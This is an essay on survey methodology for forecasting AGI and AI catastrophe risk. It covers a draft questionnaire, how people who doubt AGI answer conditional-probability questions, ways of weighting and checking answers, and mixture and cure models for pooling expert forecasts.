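This draft puts the points above into practice. The panel vote in question 6 comes soon enough for organisers to score the forecasts.

**Definitions, repeated beside each question**

*AGI* means an AI system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can do at least 90% of the tasks as well as a professional in the top tenth of that occupation in 2025. A system counts regardless of its cost or whether it has been released.

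An *AI catastrophe* means that more than 10% of the people alive at the start of some five-year period die by the end of it, and that this probably wouldn't have happened without AI.

You can enter any percentage from 0 to 100, including decimals such as 0.01. Please give your own view, except where a question asks what other people will say.

**Questions**

1. How likely is it that AGI will exist by the end of 2100?
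2. Suppose AGI does arrive by the end of 2100. By what year is there a 25% chance that it has arrived? A 50% chance? A 75% chance?
3. Suppose again that AGI arrives by the end of 2100. How likely is an AI catastrophe by the end of 2100? Include any catastrophe that happens before AGI arrives.
4. Now suppose that AGI does not arrive by the end of 2100. How likely is an AI catastrophe by then? Include any catastrophe that itself prevents AGI.
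5. Please stop supposing anything about AGI. Considering everything, including your own doubts about whether AGI will arrive, how likely is an AI catastrophe by the end of 2100?
6. In January 2031, we will ask a panel of 50 experts whether AGI, as defined here, already exists. How likely is it that more than half will say yes? And how likely is it that AGI will in fact exist by then?
7. Suppose the governments of the US and China agree next year to delay AGI by ten years, and the agreement works. What would your answer to question 5 be then?
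8. Did any of these questions ask you to imagine something you consider impossible or meaningless? If so, which one, and how did you answer it?

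## Getting usable answers from people who doubt AGI

Suppose someone fills in that questionnaire, gives AGI a 1% chance of arriving by 2100, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 2% if it does. Her answers imply that AGI adds 0.02 percentage points to the overall risk, or one chance in 5,000. If she had written 20% instead of 2%, it would add 0.2 points. She can be wrong by a factor of ten about how dangerous AGI would be and still feel about equally safe, so she has little reason to think hard before answering.

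An analyst can't work out an expert's conditional risk from her other answers if she rounds them. Suppose she gives AGI a 1% chance and puts the risk at 2% with AGI and 0.1% without it. Her overall risk should then be 0.119%, but hardly anyone would write that. If she rounds it to 0.1%, the analyst would calculate a conditional risk of 0.1%. If she rounds it up to 0.2%, the analyst would get about 10%. The results differ so much because the calculation divides by the 1% chance of AGI, which multiplies any rounding error by 100.

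Asking how likely "AGI and a catastrophe" is and dividing that by the probability of AGI doesn't help. Zhao, Shah and Osherson (2009), in *On the provenance of judgments of conditional probability*, tested this kind of calculation on 557 members of the public with twelve pairs of future events, such as humans walking on Mars by 2050 and NASA merging with the European Space Agency by 2030. When people directly judged the probability of one event assuming the other, their answers averaged 45%. Probabilities calculated from separate answers about both events together and about the assumed event alone averaged 91%, and exceeded 100% for five of the twelve pairs. In two other experiments, people judged brief displays of coloured shapes, for which there was a correct answer. The direct answers were usually much closer to it than the calculated ones, and people tended to overestimate how often two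 features occurred together.

A survey should therefore ask for the conditional risk directly. An analyst who has only joint answers can still estimate it by dividing the probability of "AGI and a catastrophe" by the sum of the probabilities of "AGI and a catastrophe" and "AGI and no catastrophe". For the twelve pairs of events, this method gave 50%, close to the direct answers.

### Supposing something unlikely

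The usual account of how people answer such questions goes back to a footnote by the philosopher Frank Ramsey. He wrote that two people who argue about what will happen if *p* are "adding *p* hypothetically to their stock of knowledge" (quoted in *Williamson on indicatives and suppositional heuristics*). Psychologists call this the *Ramsey test*. *Bayesian reasoning with ifs and ands and ors* (Cruz, Baratgin and colleagues, 2015) describes it as a mental simulation. You suppose that *p* is true, change whatever other beliefs you must to stay consistent, and then judge how likely the outcome is.

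On this account, even someone who gives a condition no chance can have a probability conditional on it, because conditional probabilities don't come from dividing one probability by another. A woman who is certain that she won't jump off the roof today knows what would happen if she did. Similarly, a person who thinks AGI is impossible may still have a definite opinion about what it would do.

Experiments mostly support the account. In *The probability of causal conditionals* (Over, Hadjichristidis and colleagues, 2007), people judged how probable causal statements of the form "if *p* then *q*" were. Such statements resemble questions about AI risk. The probability of *q* given *p* predicted their judgments far better than the probability of *q* without *p* or the probability of *p* itself, so people seem to have largely kept their doubts about the condition out of their answers.

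In *Evidence for the Jeffrey Table*, Wang and Zhu (2019) found that people judged conditional statements by the conditional probability even when the condition was false, provided they had relevant knowledge. That proviso is a problem for questions about AGI, since nobody has seen one. There is also little evidence on conditions that people find very unlikely but not false. In the experiment with future events, even the least likely condition got an average probability of 22%, far above 1%.

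### How the answer goes wrong

A doubter may replace AGI with something she finds believable, such as a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes. If she then puts the risk at 2%, she is sincerely answering a question about a different system, and researchers can't tell this from the number alone. The survey can help by including examples of what the system can do, such as running a company for a year or doing a chemist's research without help. It can also ask her what she pictured.

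Other doubters can't set aside their doubt when they answer the conditional question. They repeat their estimate of the overall risk, or they give the probability that AGI arrives and causes a catastrophe. For the respondent whose estimates were 1% and 2%, that would be 0.02%. This second mistake is common in experiments. Evans, Handley and Over (2003), in *Conditionals and conditional probability*, told people how often each combination of *p* and *q* occurred and asked how probable "if *p* then *q*" was. Half gave the conditional probability, and most of the rest gave the probability of *p* and *q* together.

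Experts probably make this mistake less often. Evans, Handley and colleagues (2007), in *Thinking about conditionals*, tested 120 people and found that those who gave the conditional probability also scored higher on a test of general intelligence. The topic matters too. According to *Understanding Conditionals in the East*, about 15% of people gave the joint probability in tasks with coloured chips, but researchers don't find such answers for everyday statements, such as one about global warming. The wording "suppose AGI arrives" should also help, because people asked "how probable is it that if *p* then *q*?" have to work out for themselves that they should set their doubts aside.

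Practice may reduce the mistake further. *The empirical study of norms is just what we are missing* reports that nearly half of adults read "if" as "and", but that many of them switch to the conditional probability during an experiment without any feedback. A survey could start with a question like this one:

*A box holds 1,000 tickets. Ten are red, and two of the red ones win a prize. Suppose you draw a red ticket. How likely is it to win?*

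A survey can start with a practice question about a box in which 1% of the tickets are red and 20% of the red tickets win. It asks how likely a ticket is to win if it is red. The answer is 20%. Someone who writes 0.2% has given the chance of drawing a ticket that is both red and a winner, and the survey can explain the difference before asking about AGI.

Some people who doubt AGI refuse to answer, or enter any number to get past a compulsory field. Zhao and colleagues note that an answer of 50% may just mean the respondent doesn't know. A box marked "I can't answer this", with space for a reason, gives the analyst more information than a number the respondent doesn't believe.

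Conditional questions are hardest for people who would have to give up a large part of what they believe to suppose that AGI exists. Someone who agrees with Landgrebe and Smith that no mathematics can model human intelligence well enough has to suppose that she is wrong about mathematics or about the brain, and she may have no idea what else would then be different. Any number she entered would mean little. Some people in this position object only to calling a machine intelligent, and a definition based on what the system can do avoids that objection, but the others need the "can't answer" box.

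The table shows what some of these mistakes look like for a doubter who gives AGI a 1% chance and really believes the risk is 2% with AGI and 0.1% without it.

| What she did | Risk if AGI arrives | Risk if it doesn't | Overall risk | What the analyst sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposed AGI | 2% | 0.1% | 0.12% | Overall risk close to the risk without AGI |
| Pictured a weaker system | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.12% | Nothing unusual |
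| Repeated her overall risk | 0.12% | 0.1% | 0.12% | The same answer with AGI and overall |
| Gave the joint probability | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.12% | Overall risk higher than both conditional risks |

If she rounds everything to one decimal place, the last row becomes 0%, 0.1% and 0.1%, and the contradiction disappears. Small answers therefore need more decimal places than most survey forms allow.

### "If AGI is built" and "if AGI had been built"

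Changing the tense of a condition can change the answer. In an example from a lecture on *The psychology of conditionals* (Over, 2019), the police know that either the butler or the cook murdered the master of a country house. They conclude that if the butler did not do it, the cook did. After finding out that the butler did it, they say that if he had not done it, there would have been no murder, not that the cook would have done it.

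Someone who doubts AGI can give two different answers when asked how risky it would be if it were built. Suppose she sees a 0.8% chance that larger language models will lead to AGI and a 0.2% chance that an entirely new kind of system will. She puts the risk at 10% for the language models and 1% for the new system. If AGI is built, her estimates imply an 80% chance that she was wrong about language models, so her conditional risk is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 1%, or 8.2%. But she may imagine that AGI has been built while still assuming that language models can't do it. She then considers only the new kind of system and answers 1%.

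A survey about future risk needs the 8.2% figure, because anyone who uses it once AGI exists will live in a world where the doubters were wrong about something. The surer a respondent is that AGI won't come, the more likely she is to treat the question as a fantasy and leave her other beliefs unchanged. Before asking about the risk, the survey can discourage this by asking, "Suppose you learn in 2060 that AGI exists. Which of your current views would most likely have been wrong?"

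It is unclear how often people make this mistake. Pfeifer and Stöckle-Schobel compared the two forms in experiments with 80 people and found that most answers matched the conditional probability for both. But the reasoning tasks were simple, and people didn't have to work out why they had been wrong. Over and Cruz (2023) write in *Indicative and Counterfactual Conditionals in the Psychology of Reasoning* that psychologists have studied both forms a great deal, but mostly separately.

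### Whose answers to count

Even with good wording, the analyst has to decide how much weight to give the doubters' conditional answers. In the panel of five from earlier, the three doubters put the conditional risk at 2% and the two people who expect AGI put it at 20%. The mean is 9.2% if everyone counts equally, 18.6% if the analyst weights people by the probability they give to AGI, and 20% if the analyst leaves the doubters out.

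The best argument for counting everyone equally is that predicting AGI and judging its dangers are different skills. A security engineer who thinks nobody will ever build AGI may still know a lot about what a careless company would do with it. But equal weighting also gives a number someone made up in ten seconds as much influence as one that someone else has thought about for years.

Weighting each answer by the respondent's probability of AGI gives people who expect AGI credit for foreseeing it. But someone who gives AGI a 90% chance would count ninety times as much as someone who gives it 1%, and it is hard to believe that she knows ninety times as much about the danger. Respondents who understood the method could also gain influence by exaggerating how likely they think AGI is.

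Leaving out the doubters keeps any meaningless answers they give from affecting the average, but the average then describes a different group of people. If an analyst drops everyone who puts the chance of AGI below 10% and reports that "experts put the risk at 20%", the figure covers only experts who already took AGI seriously. A cut-off of 5% might have given a different result.

Separate figures for people who doubt AGI and people who expect it, here 2% and 20%, let readers see the disagreement and decide how much weight to give each group. The figures still depend on the cut-off used to divide the groups, and in a small survey each group may have only a few members. Readers who need one number also have to combine the figures themselves, probably less carefully than the analyst would.

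Reporting separate figures alongside the equally weighted mean seems safest. An analyst should exclude an answer about risk only if the answer itself is flawed, for example because it contains a contradiction or the respondent says she made it up. Her giving AGI a low probability is not a reason to exclude it.

Belief in AGI is a poor measure of how much someone has thought about what it would do. Landgrebe and Smith doubt that AGI is possible, yet they wrote a whole book about whether machines could take over, and plenty of people expect AGI because they read about it in the news. Someone who favours weighting might object that only believers have thought about AGI's effects. The objection has some merit, since people have little reason to study the dangers of something they consider vanishingly unlikely, and many doubters probably haven't.

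People who expect AGI also tend to have strong feelings about it. Some go into AI safety because they fear it, and others join AI companies because they hope it will cure diseases. Weighting answers by belief in AGI gives these people most of the influence, so the result will lean towards alarm or enthusiasm, depending on which of them the survey reached. They may be right, but the weights aren't evidence of that.

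It is better to ask people how much they have thought about the subject, as Grace's team did in 2023. The respondents who had thought little about it gave the same median risk as the whole sample, so giving them less weight would probably have changed the median very little.

### How one survey checked its answers

Karger and colleagues, who asked for forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress as well as overall, checked every participant's median forecasts for seven warning signs:

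1. The overall forecast is very different from the one implied by the participant's scenario probabilities and conditional forecasts.
2. The overall forecast is outside the range of the three conditional forecasts.
3. The forecasts don't rise or fall steadily from slow to moderate to rapid progress.
4. The participant expects faster AI progress to push an outcome in the opposite direction from more than 85% of the others.
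5. The direction of the effect differs between 2030 and 2050.
6. The number is implausible, such as annual economic growth above 30%.
7. Unemployment and the shares of jobs in different sectors add up to more than 100%.

The researchers emailed the economists, AI experts and superforecasters whose answers had any of these flags. They explained the problem, listed the flagged answers and invited people to revise them, but said that nobody had to change an answer that reflected a real belief. Participants who reported spending a lot of time on this could get another $50. The researchers didn't contact members of the public.

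After the revisions, they excluded answers only if the overall forecast fell outside the range of the conditional ones. The three scenarios cover every possibility, so the overall forecast should be an average of the three conditional forecasts, weighted by the scenarios' probabilities. Whatever those probabilities are, the average can't fall outside the range of the three forecasts. The other flags can catch reasonable opinions, such as the view that moderate progress would destroy more jobs than rapid progress.

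The exclusions were also narrow. If a participant failed the check for growth in 2030, the main analysis dropped only their growth forecasts for 2030.

All this hardly changed the results. The economists' median forecast for overall growth stayed at 2.5% for both 2030 and 2050. Their median forecast assuming rapid progress fell from 3.5% to 3.3% for 2030 and stayed at 3.5% for 2050. The AI experts' forecast for the share of adults in the labour force in 2050, also assuming rapid progress, fell from 55% to 54%. The largest change in any expert group's median for that share was about one percentage point.

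The number of usable answers fell much more for the public than for experts. In the charts of growth forecasts, which leave out anyone with a missing answer, the public sample fell from 401 to 261, while the three expert groups together fell from 159 to 146. Part of that difference may be because experts, unlike the public, got emails giving them a chance to correct their mistakes. Even with a third of the public sample left out, its median forecast for growth in 2050 given rapid progress fell only from 5% to 4.5%.

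A survey on AI risk shouldn't count on the same stability. A misplaced decimal point has little effect on a median, but it can change a mean a lot when most answers are below 5%. The flag for unusual directions could also pressure sincere dissenters. Someone who thinks AGI would lower the risk of catastrophe by helping to prevent pandemics would get an email asking her to recheck her answer.

The checks also miss the mistake that matters most here. Suppose a doubter gives AGI a 5% chance, puts the risk at 5% with AGI and 1% without it, and then gives 5% as her overall risk. Her overall risk should be 1.2%, but she passes the check used for exclusion because 5% is within the range from 1% to 5%. She also passes the comparison with the implied forecast, because the rule flags an answer only if it differs from the implied one by more than five times the answer itself. For probabilities, that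 can happen only when the stated overall risk is too low. A survey on risk needs a stricter rule, such as flagging any overall risk that is more than twice or less than half the implied one.

### Do doubters forecast smaller effects?

If people who doubt rapid progress can't really imagine it, they might forecast smaller effects from it. Karger and colleagues looked at this by splitting participants at the median probability they gave to rapid progress. The table gives each half's median forecasts for a world with rapid progress.

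| Group | Growth in 2030, lower half / upper half | Growth in 2050, lower half / upper half | Share of adults in the labour force in 2050, lower half / upper half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.5% / 3.3% | 3.3% / 4.0% | 54.3% / 56.0% |
| AI experts | 3.6% / 4.0% | 5.4% / 5.0% | 53.0% / 55.4% |
| Superforecasters | 4.0% / 3.5% | 4.0% / 3.7% | 50.0% / 58.0% |
| General public | 4.0% / 3.5% | 5.0% / 4.0% | 57.5% / 58.6% |

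The people who thought rapid progress less likely did not generally forecast smaller effects. In every group they expected fewer adults in the labour force in 2050, and in most comparisons they expected faster growth. These differences are too small and uncertain to show that doubters expect larger effects. The two halves' forecasts overlap heavily, and the superforecasters' eight-point gap comes from 34 people. The study's breakdown of the disagreement also fits the first finding, as most of it was about the effects of very capable AI rather than how soon it would come.

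Participants also seem to have taken the scenario seriously. Economists who expected growth of at least 5% in 2030 under rapid progress gave a median of 46.6% for the labour force share in 2050, while the median among the others was 58%. People picking numbers at random would be unlikely to connect growth and jobs in this way.

This is encouraging for surveys about AGI, but it doesn't show how people who give AGI a 1% chance would answer. The lower half included everyone at or below the median, and they doubted rapid progress by 2030, a much milder view than doubting AGI altogether. Participants also had several paragraphs describing what AI could do in each scenario, so a survey that just says "suppose AGI arrives" may get worse answers. Economic growth is also a more familiar subject than human extinction. In Field's survey, people who thought AGI was too distant to worry about were somewhat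 more likely to call catastrophic risks overstated.

### A test for an ignored condition

An analyst can look for ignored conditions by comparing doubters with expecters. Let *p* be a person's probability of AGI, *q* the risk with AGI, *r* the risk without it, and *u* the overall risk. Since *u* = *pq* + (1 − *p*)*r*,

*q* − *u* = (1 − *p*)(*q* − *r*)

If an expert gives AGI a 1% chance, the gap between her conditional and overall risk estimates should be 99% of the difference she thinks AGI makes to the risk. If she gives AGI a 90% chance, the gap should be only 10% of that difference. Doubters should therefore have wider gaps, unless they think AGI makes much less difference to the risk.

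1. Separate the respondents who give AGI less than 20% from those who give it more than 80%.
2. In each group, count how many gave the same answer for the risk with AGI and the overall risk. If this is as common among doubters as among expecters, many doubters have probably ignored the condition.
3. Look at the risk without AGI for each doubter with matching answers. If it is clearly lower, as in the example with 5%, 1% and 5%, her answers contradict one another. If all three answers are the same, she may really think AGI makes no difference, so read her comments or ask her.
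4. In the next survey, give a random half of the respondents a much weaker system to suppose, such as a slightly better version of today's chatbots. If the doubters in both halves give about the same risk, they are probably not responding to the condition.

Growth forecasts allow a rough version of the comparison. Among the half of economists who thought rapid progress less likely, the median forecast rose from 2.2% overall to 3.5% assuming rapid progress, a gap of 1.3 points. Among the other half it rose from 2.6% to 3.3%, or 0.7 points. Doubters also had the wider gap among superforecasters and the public, but not among AI experts, where it was 1.1 points for doubters and 1.3 for the rest. In all four groups, the doubters' forecasts moved by at least one point when they assumed rapid progress, so most of them can't have just repeated their overall forecast.

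## Modelling the panel as more than one group

An analyst who splits economists at the median, or at 20% and 80%, decides where one group ends before looking at the answers. A *mixture model* instead estimates the boundaries from the answers. It assumes that the answers come from two or more groups, each with its own typical answer and spread, and estimates each group's size and which group each person probably belongs to.

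### Worlds and people

A survey on AGI contains two kinds of mixture that are easy to confuse. If an expert gives AGI a 60% chance, her overall risk estimate combines worlds with AGI and worlds without it, weighted 60% and 40% by her beliefs about the future. The panel is also a mixture of different kinds of people. If 40% of its members expect AGI, that 40% is a share of the panel rather than anyone's belief about the future.

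The share of panellists who expect AGI depends on who is invited, so it is not itself the probability of AGI. If the organisers invited another hundred safety researchers, the share would rise, but AGI would be no more likely. The share equals the probability only for someone who thinks each panellist is equally likely to be right. Using the plain mean as a probability relies on this assumption.

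### Fitting two groups to twelve answers

Suppose twelve people put the probability of AGI by 2100 at 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%. The model uses the natural logarithm of the odds, or *log-odds*, because percentages bunch up near 0% and 100%. On this scale, 50% becomes 0, 5% becomes −2.94 and 95% becomes 2.94.

If *y* is one person's answer in log-odds, the two-group model gives it the density

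f(y) = w₁ × N(y; μ₁, σ₁) + w₂ × N(y; μ₂, σ₂)

where w₁ and w₂ are the groups' shares, which add up to 1, and N(y; μ, σ) is the height at *y* of a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ. The *likelihood* of the whole data set is the product of the twelve densities:

L = f(y₁) × f(y₂) × … × f(y₁₂)

Fitting the model means finding the shares, means and spreads that make L as large as possible. If we knew who belonged to which group, we could just average each group's answers. If we knew the averages, we could work out who belonged where. The usual method, *expectation–maximisation*, starts from a guess and alternates between the two:

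1. Guess the shares, means and spreads.
2. For each person, multiply each group's share by the height of its curve at her answer. Her probability of belonging to a group is that group's part of the total.
3. Recalculate the shares, means and spreads, counting each person towards each group in proportion to her membership probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The first guess gives the two groups equal shares, means of −3 for the doubters and 1 for the expecters (about 5% and 73%), and a spread of 1.5 each. At 20%, or −1.39 in log-odds, the doubters' curve is about twice as high as the expecters', so the person who gave that answer has a 33% chance of being an expecter. The first recalculation moves the expecters' mean to 77% and narrows the spread to 1.24, which lowers her chance of being an expecter. The estimates settle within ten rounds.

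| Answer | Log-odds | Chance of being an expecter, first round | Chance of being an expecter, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.60 | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| 5% (two people) | −2.94 | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | −2.20 | 11% | 0.2% |
| 20% | −1.39 | 33% | 6% |
| 50% | 0 | 86% | 96% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 96% | 99.9% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

In the final fit, 58% of the panel are doubters with a typical answer of 4.5%, and 42% are expecters with a typical answer of 81%. Both groups have the same spread, 1.03.

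The model restricts the groups to a shared spread because otherwise there would be no best fit. If each group could have its own spread, one group could centre exactly on the two answers of 5% and narrow towards zero width. Its curve would then rise without limit, and so would the likelihood. Analysts also prevent this by setting a minimum spread or by using a Bayesian fit.

A Bayesian fit starts from a prior distribution for every share, mean and spread. The prior for the spreads can, for example, make very small values unlikely. The fit then produces thousands of plausible sets of values instead of a single best one, which shows how uncertain the estimates are. The analyst has to tell the software that the first group has the lower mean, since otherwise the labels can swap between one set of values and the next. Even if we knew which group each person belonged to, with twelve people we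 could only place the doubters' typical answer between about 2% and 9%, and the expecters' between about 63% and 91%. The expecters' share could be anywhere from 13% to 70%.

Membership probabilities let an analyst compare the groups on other questions without choosing a cut-off. The person who answered 20% would have a 6% weight in the expecters' average conditional risk and a 94% weight in the doubters'. But the probabilities can make people look more committed to one side than they are. The person who answered 50% is undecided about AGI, yet the model gives her a 96% probability of being an expecter because it has only two groups and her answer is closer to 81% than to 4.5% in log-odds.

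### How many groups?

Most people who looked at those twelve answers would say they fall into two camps. The statistics are much less sure. A common yardstick is the *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC), which rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters:

BIC = −2 × ln L + k × ln n

Here *k* is the number of parameters and *n* the number of people, and a lower BIC is better. The one-group model has two parameters and a log-likelihood of −27.8, so its BIC is 60.5. The model with two groups and a shared spread has four parameters and a log-likelihood of −25.1, so its BIC is 60.2. This difference of less than half a point is negligible. With 120 people and the same pattern of answers, the two-group model's BIC would be 44 points lower. A mixture model may therefore be unable to confirm a real division in a panel the size of many expert workshops.

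With a large panel, the model can instead find too many groups. It assumes that each group's answers follow a bell curve, but real answers do so only approximately. If one camp's answers are lopsided, two bell curves fit them better than one, so the software reports two groups where there is one. *Identifying Mixtures of Mixtures Using Bayesian Estimation* (2015) gives an example with simulated data in four clusters, some irregular in shape. An ordinary mixture of bell curves found seven groups. A model that let each cluster be a mixture of several curves recovered the four.

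Collecting more answers doesn't fix this. *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (2020) proves that if the curve assumed for each group is even slightly wrong, the probability that a Bayesian mixture gives to any particular number of groups goes to zero as the data grow. The model keeps adding groups to make up for the error in the curve. *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (2015) notes that when the groups are only a convenient description, there is no true number to find, though the fitted groups can still help in exploring the data.

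An analyst can still test whether a division reflects a real difference among the experts by refitting the model with more flexible curves and seeing whether the groups remain. A better test is to check whether the groups differ on questions left out of the fit. If people sorted by their probability of AGI also give different reasons in the comment boxes, the division is probably more than an artifact of assuming a bell curve.

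Correlated answers alone don't show that a panel contains separate groups. According to Field, his experts cluster around two views, that AI is a controllable tool or that it is an uncontrollable agent. His evidence is a network of correlations. For example, experts who think AI will have no goals of its own also tend to think we can always turn it off. The same correlations would appear if the experts were spread along a single scale from relaxed to alarmed, with most near the middle.

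The 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace's team offers better evidence, at least for one question. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) examined the probability each respondent gave to full automation of labour by various years. For 2080 and 2100, he found one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%. For HLMI, opinions varied widely but were not strongly divided at any date.

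Even the full-automation clusters need careful interpretation. The probabilities come from curves fitted to each person's three answers, so most respondents never gave a figure for 2080 or 2100. The survey also asked half of them for dates and the other half for probabilities, and the two versions produced different answers. Respondents asked for a probability gave full automation a median chance of 10% within 50 years. Those asked for dates gave medians of 40 years for a 10% chance and 70 years for a 50% chance, which implies a chance of over 20% at 50 years. If an analyst's model doesn't include which version each person answered, it may produce two groups that partly reflect the difference in wording.

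### Round numbers and zeros

People answer in round numbers, so an analyst using a mixture model can mistake a cluster of answers at 5% or 50% for a group of like-minded people. One remedy is to treat each answer as a range. *Rationalizing Rational Expectations* (2020) treats an answer of 5% from someone who rounds to the nearest five points as anything between 2.5% and 7.5%. In the likelihood, the analyst replaces the height of the probability density curve at 5% with the area under it between those two limits. But people round differently, and the same person may round to the nearest ten in the middle of the scale and to the nearest one near zero. *Sex, lies and self-reported counts* (2014) estimates the rounding habits along with the true values, but it does so for counts and uses repeated answers from the same people, whereas most AI surveys have only one answer per person.

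Answers of 0% distort the fit more, because the log-odds of 0% is minus infinity. Suppose a thirteenth panellist answers 0% and the analyst records it as one in a million, or −13.8 in log-odds. The best two-group fit with a shared spread then puts her alone in one group and the other twelve panellists in the other. That group includes people who answered 1% and 95%, because their answers are closer to each other in log-odds than to hers. If the analyst had recorded her answer as 1%, the fit would have put her with the doubters.

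Treating the answer as a range avoids the arbitrary choice. If the form accepted only whole numbers, 0% means anything below 0.5%. The doubters' curve gives that range a probability of about 1.5%, which is low but high enough to keep a single zero from dominating the fit. When many people answer 0%, it is more honest to model them as a separate group with its own share of the panel. This applies to full automation, which at least 15% of those asked for probabilities in 2023 gave a 0% chance of happening within 50 years.

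### Dates for something that may never happen

Medical statisticians have a model for events that never happen to some people. Cancer may return in some patients after treatment and not in others, and nobody can tell at first which patients have escaped it. A *cure model* describes the share of patients still free of the disease after time *t*. With AGI in place of the disease, it reads

S(t) = (1 − π) + π × S₀(t)

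S(t) is a forecaster's probability that AGI hasn't arrived by time *t*, and π is her probability that it ever will. S₀(t) is her probability that it hasn't arrived by time *t*, given that it eventually will. S₀(t) falls from 1 to 0, so S(t) falls from 1 to 1 − π, her probability that AGI never arrives. Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, trace such models to the 1940s and mention uses in medicine, credit scoring and engineering.

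This mixture is over possible worlds rather than groups of experts. The easiest way to fit it is to ask experts about each part separately, as LEAP did by asking first whether AGI would arrive before 2100 and then when. But LEAP's remaining 20% is the chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, so it overstates the chance that AGI never arrives.

Older surveys can be used to put limits on π even if they had no question about it. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, a respondent who ticked "never" for the date at which HLMI is 50% likely was in effect putting π below 50%. If everyone who ticked "never" for one probability also ticked it for the higher ones, the poll's counts of "never" imply that two people had a π below 10%, five were between 10% and 50%, 21 were between 50% and 90%, and the other 142 or so were at 90% or above. The panel's mean probability that HLMI would ever exist was therefore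 between 82% and 96%.

Averaging several people's S(t) gives another cure model. Its π is the mean of their π values, but its S₀ is the average of their S₀ curves weighted by each person's π. The timing in the pooled curve therefore comes mostly from the people who expect AGI, as the 18.6% conditional risk did in the panel of five.

### Curves that have to reach 100%

Grace's team modelled its survey responses differently. Each respondent gave three points, such as the years by which HLMI was 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The team fitted a *gamma distribution* to each set of three, then averaged the curves. Gamma distributions are a flexible family of curves for waiting times. Every one eventually reaches 100%, so they can't represent a chance that the event never happens, except by placing that probability far in the future.

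Adamczewski found further problems with the gamma curve. It has only two adjustable parameters, so it can't fit every set of three points exactly. The fitting rule also counted an error of five percentage points as equally bad at 50% and at 99%. In poor fits, the curve often matched two points and missed the third. One respondent gave 90% for 150 years ahead, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Such poor fits affected more than 15% of the data. He replaced the gamma with curves that pass through all three points.

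That repair hardly changed the overall result. Two of his other choices changed it much more. He used the median respondent's probability at each date instead of the mean, and he combined the answers about HLMI with those about full automation, reasoning that the two definitions describe nearly the same thing.

| Analysis of the 2023 survey | 20% likely by | 50% likely by | 80% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
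| Earlier method, HLMI | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Earlier method, full automation | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Adamczewski, both combined | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The model has no way to represent "never", so it converts respondents' doubts about full automation into late dates. By 2500 most respondents' curves are close to 100%, but a sizeable minority's are still low enough to keep the mean below 80% until 2843. That year reflects the minority's doubts, so it would be a mistake to read it as a forecast about the 29th century.

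Taking the median removes the odd date by removing the group's influence. Adamczewski says he has very low confidence that the median is an improvement, but he is much surer of his recommendation to show the range of individual opinion. A quarter of respondents put the chance of automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

Adamczewski's curves still rise to 100%. A cure model, which estimates a "never" share, could replace them, since AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announced that his code is open to adapt. But the data contain little to estimate that share from. Grace's team recorded written answers of "never" as 100 million years. Adamczewski reports a mean of 784,000 years for a 50% chance of full automation, so if the same rule applied there, at most eight respondents in a thousand can have written "never". The mean for a 50% chance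 of HLMI was about 1,310 years, too low for even one such answer. The form had no "never" box, so little can be inferred from these counts about how many people would have ticked one.

### Never, or just very late

The π from a fitted cure model may not mean anything. Suppose a respondent gives AGI a 10% chance within 10 years, 17% within 20 and 30% within 50. Two different curves match all three answers to the nearest percentage point. One is a cure model in which AGI has a 39% chance of ever arriving and, if it is coming, has the same chance of arriving each year until it does. The other is a *log-logistic* distribution, a long-tailed curve that approaches 100% over time.

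| Within | Cure model | Long tail |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10% | 10% |
| 20 years | 17% | 17% |
| 50 years | 30% | 30% |
| 100 years | 37% | 43% |
| 200 years | 39% | 58% |
| 1,000 years | 39% | 84% |
| Ever | 39% | 100% |

The same answers imply either a 61% or a 0% chance that AGI never comes, depending on which curve the analyst chooses.

Medical researchers call this the problem of *sufficient follow-up*. If a trial ends while patients are still relapsing, Mudunkotuwa and colleagues explain, the data can't show whether a patient who is still healthy is cured or will relapse later. *Nonparametric estimation of conditional cure models for heavy-tailed distributions* (2019) warns that researchers who wrongly believe the follow-up is long enough will overestimate the cure rate. The tutorial also cites a reanalysis of six cancer trials in which early estimates of mean survival from cure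 models could differ meaningfully from later ones, in an unpredictable direction.

In a forecasting survey, the last date in the questionnaire corresponds to the end of follow-up in a medical study. A medical check called RECeUS divides the fitted share of uncured patients who are still well at the end of the study by the share of all patients who are still well. It accepts a cure model only if the result is below 5%. In the example, 22% of the worlds that will get AGI still don't have it after 50 years, compared with 70% of all worlds. The ratio is about 31%, so the horizon is far too short. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) points out that RECeUS doesn't calculate how much follow-up would be enough. In the example, the fitted curve gives a ratio of 5% after about 116 years, though that figure assumes that the cure model is right.

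A survey organiser can settle which curve fits this respondent by asking one more question, "How likely is AGI ever to exist?", whereas doctors have to wait for longer follow-up. If the survey is only about risk this century, the choice of curve matters little, because the cure model gives AGI a 34% chance between 2026 and 2100 and the long tail gives 37%.

### Leaving the experts uncombined

Some researchers think that when experts hold different theories, the analyst should only describe the groups. The argument became prominent over a forecast of sea levels. For *The Risk of Sea Level Rise*, Titus and Narayanan collected probability distributions from twenty climate and glacier researchers in the 1990s, deliberately including climatologists who expected little warming and glaciologists who thought the West Antarctic ice sheet might collapse. They ran 10,000 simulations to produce a single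 distribution, with a 50% chance that climate change would raise the sea by more than 34 cm by 2100 and a 1% chance of more than a metre.

In a 1996 essay on when it is appropriate to combine expert judgements, the climate researcher David Keith argued against treating the share of experts who hold a theory as the probability that it is true. He thought analysts should instead work out what each expert's view implies for the decision and whether the disagreement affects it.

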